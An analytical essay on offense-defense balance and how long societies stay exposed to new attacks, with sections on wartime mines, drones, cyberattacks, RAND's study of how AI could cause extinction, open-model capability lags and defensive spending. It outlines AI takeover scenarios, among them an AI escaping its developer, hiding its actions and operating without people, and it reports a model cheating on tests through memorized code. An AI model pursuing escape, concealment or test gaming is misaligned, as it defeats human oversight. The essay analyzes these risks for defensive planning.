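The harm measured has to be something the defense would reduce, such as deaths or hours without power. Whether that harm would let an attacker win is a separate question. For a spreading disease, recent new cases, corrected for changes in testing, are a better starting point than total cases.

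Suppose a country faces one wave of disease that will kill 1,000 people a day from day 300 to day 350, and a vaccine that stops the deaths as soon as it is deployed. Bringing the vaccine forward from day 340 to day 310 saves 30,000 lives. Bringing it forward from day 400 to day 370 saves none, because the wave is over by then. Bringing it forward from day 290 to day 260 also saves none, unless the wave comes early.

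## Judging whether the damage would let the attacker prevail

The number of deaths is a poor guide to whether an attack brings victory. On May 14, 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The Dutch commander ordered his forces to stop fighting that evening, and nine million people came under German rule. German bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain between September 1940 and May 1941, but Britain kept fighting.

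*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a 2025 article from the Existential Risk Observatory, uses the bombing of Rotterdam to argue that an attacker can take control after killing very few people, in this case about one in 8,000. But the Dutch also faced a German army that had been advancing for four days, and Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. Some Dutch forces fought on from abroad. The royal family escaped to Britain, and Dutch minesweepers joined British flotillas, according to *Minesweeping in the Second World War* (Stanley, 2020).

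### What an attacker needs before the window closes

An attacker who wants to dominate its rivals needs three things while they have no adequate defense:

1. Enough damage to stop organized resistance. A country that has lost a city or a power grid can usually still fight, so the attack has to disable its government and armed forces, or the services they can't do without.
2. Its own survival, both from the attack and from the victim's response.
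3. A way to turn damage into control, such as troops to occupy the country or a believable threat to strike again.

An attacker would find it hard to ensure its own survival against an equal that has nuclear weapons. Missile submarines often stay at sea for more than two months. A pathogen that killed most people ashore would leave those crews healthy, and a cyberattack on the power grid would not disarm them.

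An attacker might avoid retaliation by hiding its responsibility, but then it couldn't make demands without revealing itself. A pathogen could also spread back to the attacker's own people. Vaccinating all of them first would take many doses and be hard to hide. If the attacker vaccinated only soldiers and officials, it would be left with a ruined economy.

### Whether one domain is enough

Some people who worry about AI takeover argue that if an attacker can win in one domain that is sufficient for takeover, defenses in every other domain fail too. This is true by definition, since "sufficient" means that winning there is enough, but it doesn't show that any such domain exists.

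Risk estimates need to separate the chance of a breakthrough from the chance of victory. Suppose an attacker tries five domains and has an independent 20 percent chance of breaking through in each. The chance of at least one breakthrough is 67 percent. If each breakthrough has only a 10 percent chance of being enough for victory, the chance of victory is 1 − 0.98^5, or just under 10 percent.

Imagined examples of a sufficient domain also tend to combine several domains. In one, an AI escapes from its developer, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer that controls a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. This plan requires hacking, persuasion, a usable weapon and a threat that governments believe, and defenders could interrupt it at any of these steps. On the other hand, the 10 percent estimate leaves out combinations of attacks that would each fail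 alone.

### The magnetic mine of 1939

At the start of the Second World War, Hans Langsdorff, captain of the German warship Graf Spee, made an argument much like the one from slow defenses. He told a British prisoner that Germany had invented the magnetic mine eight years earlier and that its best technicians had never found an antidote. He expected the mine to decide the war. According to *Fighting the Secret Weapons*, a British wartime account, he said the Royal Navy now had "to start where we began eight years ago".

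A magnetic mine lies on the seabed and explodes when a ship's steel disturbs the magnetic field around it. British sweepers were equipped to cut the mooring cables of floating mines, so they could not clear this kind. An explosion under the hull could break a ship's keel.

Britain and Germany were nearly equal in this technology. Trench Art's blog post *How Britain Beat Germany’s Magnetic Sea Mines* describes Britain's magnetic mines as more reliable, while Germany had a larger stockpile and could lay mines from aircraft. Britain was testing magnetic sweeps in August 1939 but had cut funding for a special mine-destroying ship from that year's naval budget.

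| Date | Event | Days since minelaying began |
|---|---|---|
| September 3, 1939 | German submarines start laying mines off Britain's east coast | 0 |
| October 3–4 | Mines hit two ships near Swansea, in waters that sweepers had cleared many times, and the navy realizes that they are magnetic | 31 |
| November 18–22 | Mines hit 15 merchant ships | 76–80 |
| November 23 | A naval team disarms a mine at Shoeburyness, on the Thames estuary | 81 |
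| January 4, 1940 | A ship with a huge electromagnet explodes its first mine | 123 |
| March 1940 | The navy decides to fit a towed magnetic sweep to every suitable vessel | 180–210 |

Stanley writes that in November four or five merchant ships were being lost each day and that the Port of London could barely stay open. The wartime account gives a lower figure of 15 ships in five days, or three a day. Time's *World War Black Moons* reported that Dutch and Belgian ships were staying in port, though partly because of a new British blockade.

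The navy knew what kind of mine it faced but needed a specimen to learn how it worked and how sensitive it was. On the night of November 22, sentries at Shoeburyness saw an aircraft drop something into shallow water. Officers from HMS Vernon, the navy's mine school, found a mine in the mud before dawn and waited for the next low tide. That afternoon, John Ouvry and a petty officer took it apart with nonmagnetic tools while two colleagues watched from a distance, so that someone would know which step had gone wrong if it exploded. (Stanley dates this a day later.) The mine reached Vernon the next day, and experts worked out its mechanism in 12 hours.

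One countermeasure was degaussing, running an electric current through a cable around the hull to cancel the ship's magnetism. At one point, shipyards were using 1,200 miles of cable a week. According to The Engineer's *November 1945*, Britain could start quickly because it had studied the magnetism of ships before the war while developing its own mines. Sweepers also began towing electric cables that set off mines at a safer distance.

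Capturing the mine therefore removed most of Germany's eight-year advantage within hours, but the new mine-destroying ship didn't have its first success until about six weeks later, and the order to equip the fleet took more than three months. Losses in January alone came to 90,000 tonnes. By the end of April, mines of all kinds had sunk 133 ships in British waters, about one every two days.

The gap gave Germany a temporary advantage but did not decide the war. Even at five sinkings a day, Britain would have lost 615 ships between the start of minelaying and the first success in January. That would have been a terrible loss for a country with several thousand ships, but not an immediate defeat. Germany also had no quick way to turn sunken ships into control of Britain. Starving the country would have taken months, and the German army did not reach the Channel until May 1940. Germany might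 have done better to wait until it could lay far more mines at once, before Britain had a specimen to study.

Germany kept introducing new types of mine after Britain adopted degaussing. Those introduced in May 1940 needed a second magnetic sweep, and in August British sweepers found mines that let several ships pass before exploding. Mines triggered by sound appeared in October. The navy recovered one late that month and before the end of the year was widely fitting a vibrating hammer that made enough noise to set them off, so this time Britain needed at most three months to respond.

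### Six weeks of advantage in Ukraine

Adaptation has been faster in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, had a 70 percent success rate when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adjusted its jamming, the rate was 6 percent. At those rates, hitting ten targets would have taken about 14 shells at first and about 167 six weeks later.

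Most small attack drones depend on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. In 2024, Russia began using drones that trail a fiber-optic cable instead, which shifted the advantage to the attacker because jamming doesn't affect the cable. Defenders had to use physical measures, such as hanging nets over roads or shooting the drones down, and putting up nets takes much longer than changing software. However, the cable's weight reduces the drone's payload, and the cable can snag or break.

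These drones helped Russia attack the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops in its Kursk region, and Ukraine lost most of the territory it held there in March 2025. Russia also had more troops and help from North Korean soldiers, so it is uncertain how much the drones contributed. Ukraine soon used fiber-optic drones too.

The value of a temporary battlefield advantage depends on what an army can do before the advantage ends. An army that advances 300 meters a day for six weeks gains less than 13 kilometers, which may be enough to take a town but not a country more than 1,000 kilometers wide. A longer window or a faster advance would change the result, so estimating whether a gap is decisive requires estimating how quickly the attacker can exploit it.

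### Why no cyberattack has been decisive alone

*The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no cyber capability has had a decisive effect on a battlefield by itself. Cyberattacks helped Russia against Georgia in 2008 and the United States during its operation in Venezuela, when Caracas briefly lost power as American forces went in. In both cases the attacker was far stronger, and troops achieved the result. Cyberattacks did less for Russia in 2022 against Ukraine, a closer match. Russia attacked Ukraine's communications and energy systems as it invaded, but the attacks were limited in scale and Ukraine recovered quickly.

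One explanation is a trade-off that the researcher Lennart Maschmeyer calls the subversive trilemma. An attacker who wants more speed, more intense effects or more control over them usually has to give up some of the other two. A fast operation, for example, leaves less time to learn how a target works, so its effects may be weak or unpredictable.

Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI could change this, because most of the limits come from how many people can find targets, write exploits and run operations. They propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If crews can restore 40 systems a day and attackers disable 30, the ratio is 0.75 and the crews keep up. If attackers disable 60 a day, the ratio is 1.5 and the backlog grows by 20 a day, reaching 1,200 systems after two months, even though each outage is reversible.

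This is a useful test for lasting damage, the first of the attacker's three needs. But it doesn't show that such a campaign is possible, because attackers may run out of exploitable flaws or defenders may disconnect systems before repairing them. Four of the paper's five authors also work for Dreadnode or Cisco, which have AI security businesses. Even if an attack disabled a country's computers, its army might still be able to fight, so the attacker would need some other way to take control.

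### RAND's search for a way AI could kill everyone

In September 2026, Anthropic researchers publicly warned that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported. A RAND team had examined in 2025 how AI might physically do that. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team examined three methods and asked only whether AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try.

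The first was nuclear war. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. Missiles leave little time to respond, but there are too few warheads to reach such a widely spread population.

The second was disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100 percent lethal and that AI could spread them around the world quickly. The main obstacle was that communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, so AI would have to find and kill them later. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team could neither establish that this was a likely extinction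 risk nor rule it out.

The third was deliberately heating the planet with industrial gases much more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons would make the Earth uninhabitable, and the gases last for centuries. People would have much more time to notice this attack. If hidden factories made ten megatons a year, they would take 30 years to make 300 megatons, and the AI would have to evade international monitoring the whole time.

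The team concluded that AI would need four things for any of these plans: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. The fourth is a form of the attacker's need to survive. The team added that if enough people died, the power plants and other infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down.

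*Extinction of the human species* likewise treats people's ability to learn about a threat and respond as a barrier to extinction. But extinction is much harder to achieve than victory. A few thousand survivors on remote islands could preserve the species without being able to defend a state. The Existential Risk Observatory makes this objection to RAND, and adds that an AI already in control could kill everyone later, by any method and without hurrying.

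The objection is right about the threshold, so RAND's doubts about extinction don't show that takeover is equally difficult. It is less convincing about how an attacker would reach that threshold, because the Rotterdam example depends on an invading army. RAND also considered combined attacks, including one where a less lethal pathogen might be enough because the attacker also launched nuclear weapons at the places where people survived.

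### Six centuries of war deaths

Tabarrok argues that the offense-defense balance rarely changes, based partly on a graph of deaths in war per person from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies enormously from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. He adds that the cost of reading a human genome fell a millionfold without any noticeable increase in biological attacks. Anyone who expects AI to be different therefore has to explain why it would differ from these earlier technologies.

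His tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and a hacker has to protect its own computers. If a technology makes attacking easier for everyone, each side gains as an attacker and loses as a defender.

The graph is weaker evidence than it looks. Deaths in war depend on how long countries are willing to fight as well as on the balance between attack and defense. The First World War killed millions even though defenders had a strong advantage for most of it. The death rate also varied between roughly 1 and 100 per 100,000 people a year. In a world of eight billion, that is a range of 80,000 to eight million deaths a year, so a flat long-run average can still include years in which millions die. The record also could not have included a total collapse, because people can only study it if their civilization has survived.

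Past attackers also faced limits that AI might remove. Biological weapons programs were slow, and few groups that wanted to cause mass death had the skill. Others were deterred. Nuclear missiles can destroy a country's cities within an hour, and no existing defense could stop a large Russian or American attack. This wide gap between attack and defense has existed between near equals for decades, yet neither side has used it to win, probably because the victim could retaliate. This suggests that a gap alone isn't enough for an attacker to win, but we can't count on retaliation to deter an attacker who can't be identified or has nothing to lose.

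History has few examples of a self-spreading attack on this scale. The closest may be the smallpox epidemic that reached the Aztec capital in 1520, though the Spanish did not plan it. It killed the ruler, Cuitláhuac, and a large part of the population, while many of the Spanish were immune because they had already had the disease. Hernán Cortés took the city the following August after a siege. Besides the damage, an attacker needs protection for its own soldiers and an army on the spot. Many of Cortés's soldiers were protected, and he had an army there, mostly Indigenous allies. His side also had steel weapons, horses and ships with cannon, so the two sides were not technological equals.

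### Defenses that need no knowledge of the attack

People can keep apart, unplug machines or run them by hand long before a vaccine or new controller is ready. These crude defenses can start without a specimen or a design, but they also cause harm, so a society can't keep them up forever.

| Crude defense | How soon it can start | What limits it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distancing | Within days of an order | Food, income and patience | Shanghai kept most of its 25 million residents at home for about two months in 2022, and some ran short of food |
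| Disconnection | Within hours | Loss of the service | Colonial Pipeline shut down its American fuel pipeline about an hour after finding a ransom note in 2021, and filling stations ran dry before it restarted five days later |
| Manual control | Within hours, if trained staff are nearby | Too few people, who get tired | Ukrainian electricity companies restored power this way in 2015 |
| Slowing down | Almost at once | Exposure to other attacks | In 1940 the British told ships in shallow water to stay below nine knots because of acoustic mines, which made them easier targets for aircraft and submarines |

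A crude defense has to last until a better one arrives. Suppose infections double every three days without a lockdown and halve every ten days under a strict one. To stop infections from growing over the long run, a country has to spend 10/13 of its time in lockdown. If a vaccine takes 300 days, that is 231 days of lockdown. If masks and smaller gatherings slow the doubling time outside lockdown to 12 days, the share falls to 10/22, or 136 days. That is still more than twice as long as Shanghai's lockdown, although the country could spread it over several periods.

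Some people can't stay at home during a lockdown, because power stations, water plants and farms need workers. If the disease kills many of these workers, or they are too frightened to come in, the lockdown may cause the collapse it was meant to prevent. Fear can also help, because people are more likely to obey a lockdown when the disease is obviously deadly.

Timing matters most for a disease with a long symptom-free period. If the disease has infected much of the population before anyone feels ill, isolation can protect only those not yet infected. Even immediate disconnection comes too late to prevent infection by a worm as fast as Slammer, so people have to rely on defenses they built beforehand.

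### When an equal attacker would prevail

An attacker no more capable than its victim would probably win if all of the following were true:

1. The attack reaches people or machines that the country can't do without before crude defenses start, or the country can't sustain those defenses until a better one arrives.
2. The damage stops the government and armed forces from resisting, and the victim either can't retaliate or doesn't know whom to retaliate against.
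3. The attacker and whatever it depends on survive.
4. The attacker can take control, by occupation or by a credible threat, before the victim or its allies recover.

A long exposure window makes the first condition more likely to be met but does little for the third, and the attacks that come closest to meeting one condition tend to fall short on another. A pathogen might do enough damage, but a state that released it would endanger its own people. A cyberattack can spare the attacker, but victims of cyberattacks have usually recovered. An attacker who combined the two, for instance by cutting communications while a disease spread, might meet more of the conditions, but the plan would have more ways to fail.

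The conditions are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities can mislead. If each has a 50 percent chance, the chance of meeting all four is about 6 percent if they are independent, but it could be as high as 50 percent if whatever makes one true also makes the others true. For example, a disease that destroyed a government might also keep its allies from helping.

An AI acting on its own would have an advantage over a state because pathogens can't infect it. It would meet the third condition if machines could maintain its power supply and computers without people. Terrorists who want only to cause mass death don't need to meet the fourth condition and may not care about the third.

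## Choosing how to shorten the gap

A government or company can try to change any term of the exposure window, but a change that helps against one kind of attack may do nothing against another. The table sorts the main options by the term they change.

| Term | Ways to change it | When the change doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Capability lead (T) | Giving defenders new AI models early, delaying open release | The attacker has equally good models, or defenders don't use the lead |
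| Preparation time (A) | Screening orders for synthetic DNA, limiting access to dangerous models | The attack comes as a surprise, unless the attacker gives up or gets caught |
| Detection delay (D) | Wastewater sequencing, network monitoring | The defender already knows about the attack |
| Decision delay (C) | Approving orders and money in advance | The response does too much harm to start on weak evidence |
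| Fielding time (L) | Keeping factories, trial networks and spare parts ready | The attack calls for something they can't make or test |
| The whole window (X) | Putting general defenses in place beforehand | Too few people or machines have them |

Screening DNA orders makes an attacker's preparation longer and riskier, but it can miss dangerous sequences. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software had missed AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

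Changing C can take little effort. *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin* (Saxton, 2026) contrasts an attacker who needs three hours with a government security team that waits weeks for permission to use a new detection rule. The figure of weeks is rough because it comes from one practitioner's account. If managers pre-approved every rule that only raises an alert, most of that wait would disappear.

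### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears in the most advanced models and when it becomes widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

She starts from the falling cost of running a model with a given capability. The first model with a dangerous capability may need one of the world's largest computing clusters, but a couple of years later a gaming computer may be able to run an equally capable one. A rule about the most advanced models applies to a few companies, but a rule meant to keep everyone from getting a particular capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people and machines each year. Kapoor and Narayanan note in their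 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable bottleneck.

Toner therefore rejects the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely, but she supports delaying its spread. To lengthen the buffer, she suggests that developers keep new models private for months or years and that researchers forecast dangerous capabilities before they arrive, for example by testing how much current models help novices. The earlier *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also proposes reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or repairing the damage.

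Toner warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She doesn't expect the strategy to work as well against AI systems that act against people on their own.

The buffer also only protects against attackers who have to wait for a capability to spread. A rival state with its own frontier models doesn't have to wait, so T is zero for the equal attacker in the argument from slow defenses. Against that attacker, defenders have to change one of the other terms.

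### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models give a rough measure of the buffer, because their developers can't withdraw them or control who uses them after release. Epoch AI, a research organization, compares models on an index that combines many tests. In May 2026, it found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about three months for October 2025.

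Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking ability for two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On the simulated 32-step corporate network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch AI's estimate for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

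| Measured by | Capability | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The two cyber estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the lag is growing. AISI's own measurements suggest it is shrinking, since AISI had found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

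The true lag could be longer than these figures indicate. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. One possible reason is that models have seen some of the answers. In a test of GLM-5.3 by the security company Irregular, memorized code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful flaw searches that reviewers examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular has also seen closed models use memorized code.

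Government testers also found large differences in ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored 32.2 percent in a joint British and American assessment, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). However, a difference in scores doesn't convert directly into months.

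Other tests suggest a shorter lag. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the lag on this test was about four months. In November the company A Security found that GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at finding flaws in web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The comparison did not include Anthropic's models.

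### What defenders can finish in four to seven months

The next table subtracts leads of four months (122 days) and seven months (213 days) from fielding times estimated earlier. It assumes that defenders start on the first day of the lead and that the attack takes no time to prepare.

| Defense | Fielding time (days) | Window with a 4-month lead (days) | Window with a 7-month lead (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
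| Fixing a known exploited flaw throughout a median organization | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Developing a vaccine as fast as Moderna's, up to authorization | 342 | 220 | 129 |
| Removing unsupported edge devices from American agencies | 548 | 426 | 335 |
| Getting one power transformer, at the average wait in 2025 | 896 | 774 | 683 |
| Replacing American train radios | 2,850 | 2,728 | 2,637 |

A lead of this length gives organizations that patch at a normal speed enough time to fix known software flaws. It isn't enough for the slowest organizations, or for flaws that nobody has reported yet. About three months after GLM-5.3 came out, open-source projects had patched only a small share of the flaws Mythos Preview reported, even with the head start from Project Glasswing.

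Defenders also lose some protection when the buffer ends, even if they install every update immediately. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. In that case, only Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can shorten the time between publishing a fix in its code and sending it to users.

The vaccine row is too optimistic because it assumes that developers know which pathogen to expect. Toner thinks the buffer has already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. That warning justifies work on vaccines for a list of known threats, but developers still don't know what an attacker might alter. The buffer is more useful for work that takes weeks or months and doesn't depend on the exact attack, such as writing trial protocols, buying respirators or training crews to run a water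 plant by hand.

Defenders may also learn of a capability after much of the buffer has passed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built with strong protections and no planned way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

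OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to AFP, and AISI announced the result on December 1. If open models follow by six to seven months, they will be able to do the same in March or April 2027, and almost half the buffer had passed before the announcement. However, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Real networks with an alert security team may stay safe for longer.

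A lead doesn't help defenders who can't use the better model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safety filters on commercial models stopped Hugging Face's investigators from using them to analyze the attack. The investigators turned to GLM-5.2 and reconstructed events from more than 17,000 log entries in hours instead of days, according to *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026). Ondrejka's company sells AI software to the military and has an interest in wider access.

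Restricting open models would lengthen T but take a tool away from some defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The patching records support Papadatos's point about hospitals, but giving trusted investigators closed models with fewer filters would address part of Delangue's concern.

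### Defenses that work against many attacks

The table compares general defenses that people can install years before an attack. The costs are approximate.

| Defense | Cost | Time to install | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators | $20 to $50 for a reusable one, plus filters | Minutes to put on, after fitting and training | About 750 million disposable ones in the American stockpile in January 2022 |
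| Portable air filters | $100 to $500 for a small room | Less than a day | Classrooms in 28 percent of surveyed American schools in 2022 |
| Germicidal light | Several hundred to a few thousand dollars per lamp | Days or weeks per building | Some hospitals and other buildings, with no reliable total |
| Memory-safe software | Modest for new code, high for rewriting old code | Years | 52 percent of 172 important open-source projects still contained unsafe code in 2024 |
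| Formally verified software | About 20 person-years of proof work for one small system | Years | A few specialized systems |

**Respirators.** American workplace rules assume that a well-fitted half-mask respirator reduces the contaminants a wearer inhales to a tenth, but protection in practice is harder to show. Mark Loeb and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 1,000 health workers to wear either N95 respirators, which filter out at least 95 percent of test particles, or ordinary medical masks. In the N95 group, 9.3 percent caught COVID-19, compared with 10.5 percent in the medical mask group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the infected workers may have caught the virus at home, where they weren't wearing a respirator or a mask.

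Respirators are most useful for keeping essential services running. Giving a $40 reusable respirator to each of 40 million essential workers would cost $1.6 billion, not counting spare filters and training. Early in 2020 the American stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. Two years later the stockpile held 750 million, about a fifth of that estimate, and the government then offered 400 million of them to the public.

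**Air filtration.** If ventilation replaces the air in a room twice an hour and a filter cleans it another four times, the amount of airborne virus settles at about a third of its former level. On a COVID-19 ward at Addenbrooke's Hospital in England, Andrew Conway Morris and colleagues detected the virus in the air on all five days before they switched on filters and on none of the five days the filters ran. Their result did not show whether filtration reduced infections, and a small randomized trial in Australian care homes, published in 2024, found no clear reduction in respiratory infections across all the residents.

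Partial protection can keep a slowly spreading outbreak from growing. Suppose each patient infects an average of 1.5 others, half of them in rooms where filters could be installed. Filters that cut transmission in those rooms by two-thirds would lower the average to 1.0, and the outbreak would stop growing. If each patient infects three others, the same filters would lower the average only to two, so officials would need other measures as well.

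**Germicidal light.** Ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling can kill germs in the air above people's heads. In a hospital in Lima, Rod Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. Among the animals that breathed untreated air, 35 percent caught the infection, compared with 9.5 percent of those that breathed air from the ward while the lamps were on. Newer lamps emit far-UVC, a shorter wavelength that penetrates skin much less, so they can shine into occupied space. In a room-sized chamber, they reduced airborne bacteria by 98 percent. The evidence from everyday settings is weaker. A randomized trial of germicidal lamps in South Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no significant reduction in respiratory infections on its main measure.

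**Safer software.** A memory-safe programming language stops a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it. Microsoft and Google have each attributed about 70 percent of serious flaws in major products to such errors. Google began writing new Android code in memory-safe languages without replacing most of the old code, and the share of Android's flaws from memory errors fell from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024.

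Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Engineers did this for seL4, a small operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. In an American military research program, professional hackers started with control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer and could not break into the rest, which seL4 kept separate. Because writing a proof is nearly all thinking, AI might make this defense much cheaper. But owners would still have to install the new software, and a proof about the code doesn't protect against a stolen password.

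### Whether better defenses make everyone safer

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls deliberately promoting defensive technologies "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration. He prefers technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority, since controls on dangerous inventions require someone to enforce them. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) groups the work into biological, physical, cyber and information defense, and reports progress on open-source vaccines and wider recognition that clean indoor air is valuable.

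*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) makes a related case for AI systems that watch for attacks. A model trained on a power grid's normal behavior could detect odd voltages before equipment fails, and one inside a DNA laboratory could stop a dangerous order. Nouri gives no costs or measured effects for these uses. Joshua Saxe, who led a security team at Meta, argues in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that AI has favored cyber defenders so far by helping them fix flaws in bulk and monitor networks. That may be true of well-staffed companies, but the backlog of patches suggests that many other organizations have not yet benefited.

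Buterin has also said that strong defenses in other domains can compensate for one domain where offense dominates. Cannons could destroy castles, for example, but they didn't make warfare as a whole clearly favor attackers. Defenses in other domains can compensate only when the attacker has to win in several domains.

A critic of defensive acceleration argued in 2026 that the offense-defense balance depends on who attacks whom and for what, so there is no single balance to improve. Suppose country A must spend three times as much to attack country B as B spends on defense, while B can attack A for a sixth of what A spends on defense. The first ratio (3) favors defense and the second (1/6) favors offense. Their product is 1/2, which the critic takes as a sign that both countries have reason to strike first.

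Improving the defense in one conflict can also encourage an attack in another. In the critic's example, a country walls off its borders to stop a neighbor's army. A second neighbor has a contagious weapon but has never used it for fear that the disease would come back across the border, and the wall removes that fear.

General defenses raise the same problem, because a state that had filtered the air in all its buildings would have less to fear from a pathogen it released. Rivals might therefore see a large stockpile of respirators as preparation for war. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar worry about missile defenses, which they limited by treaty in 1972.

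This objection matters most between rival states, where either side might attack, and much less for terrorists, who may not care about surviving. It also weakens if both sides have the defense, since a pathogen would then do less damage to the victim. Publishing designs and helping other countries buy filters would therefore be safer than protecting one country alone. The critic thinks supporters of defensive technology neglect alliances, investigations and other political work, but doesn't oppose the technology itself.

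### Comparing two ways to spend the same money

Suppose a health ministry has $300 million to prepare for a surprise attack with a contagious disease. Without new spending, the disease would go unnoticed for 60 days, officials would take five days to decide, and a vaccine would take 340 days to field. The ministry can buy sewage surveillance, which cuts the detection delay to 35 days, or a standing network for vaccine trials, which cuts the fielding time to 280 days.

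| Choice | Window until the vaccine (days) | Days removed | Cost per day removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 405 | 0 | |
| Sewage surveillance | 380 | 25 | $12 million |
| Trial network | 345 | 60 | $5 million |

Counting only days until the vaccine, the trial network is the better purchase. But earlier detection also brings forward every other response. Suppose distancing starts five days after the decision and keeps the number of new infections per day constant until the vaccine arrives. If the attack begins with ten infections, which double every ten days until distancing starts, the totals are very different:

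| Choice | Distancing starts (day) | Infections when distancing starts | Infections when the vaccine arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 1,280 | About 31,000 |
| Sewage surveillance | 45 | 226 | About 5,500 |
| Trial network | 70 | 1,280 | About 25,700 |

Sewage surveillance removes fewer than half as many days but prevents almost five times as many infections, because infections are doubling during the 25 days it removes.

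The answer depends partly on distancing. If distancing failed completely and infections kept doubling, the disease would run out of people to infect in a city of ten million after about 200 days, long before either plan delivered a vaccine. In that case, the ministry would do better to spend the money on respirators and air filters. If doctors would recognize the disease within a few days anyway, sewage surveillance would save little time, and the trial network would be the better choice.
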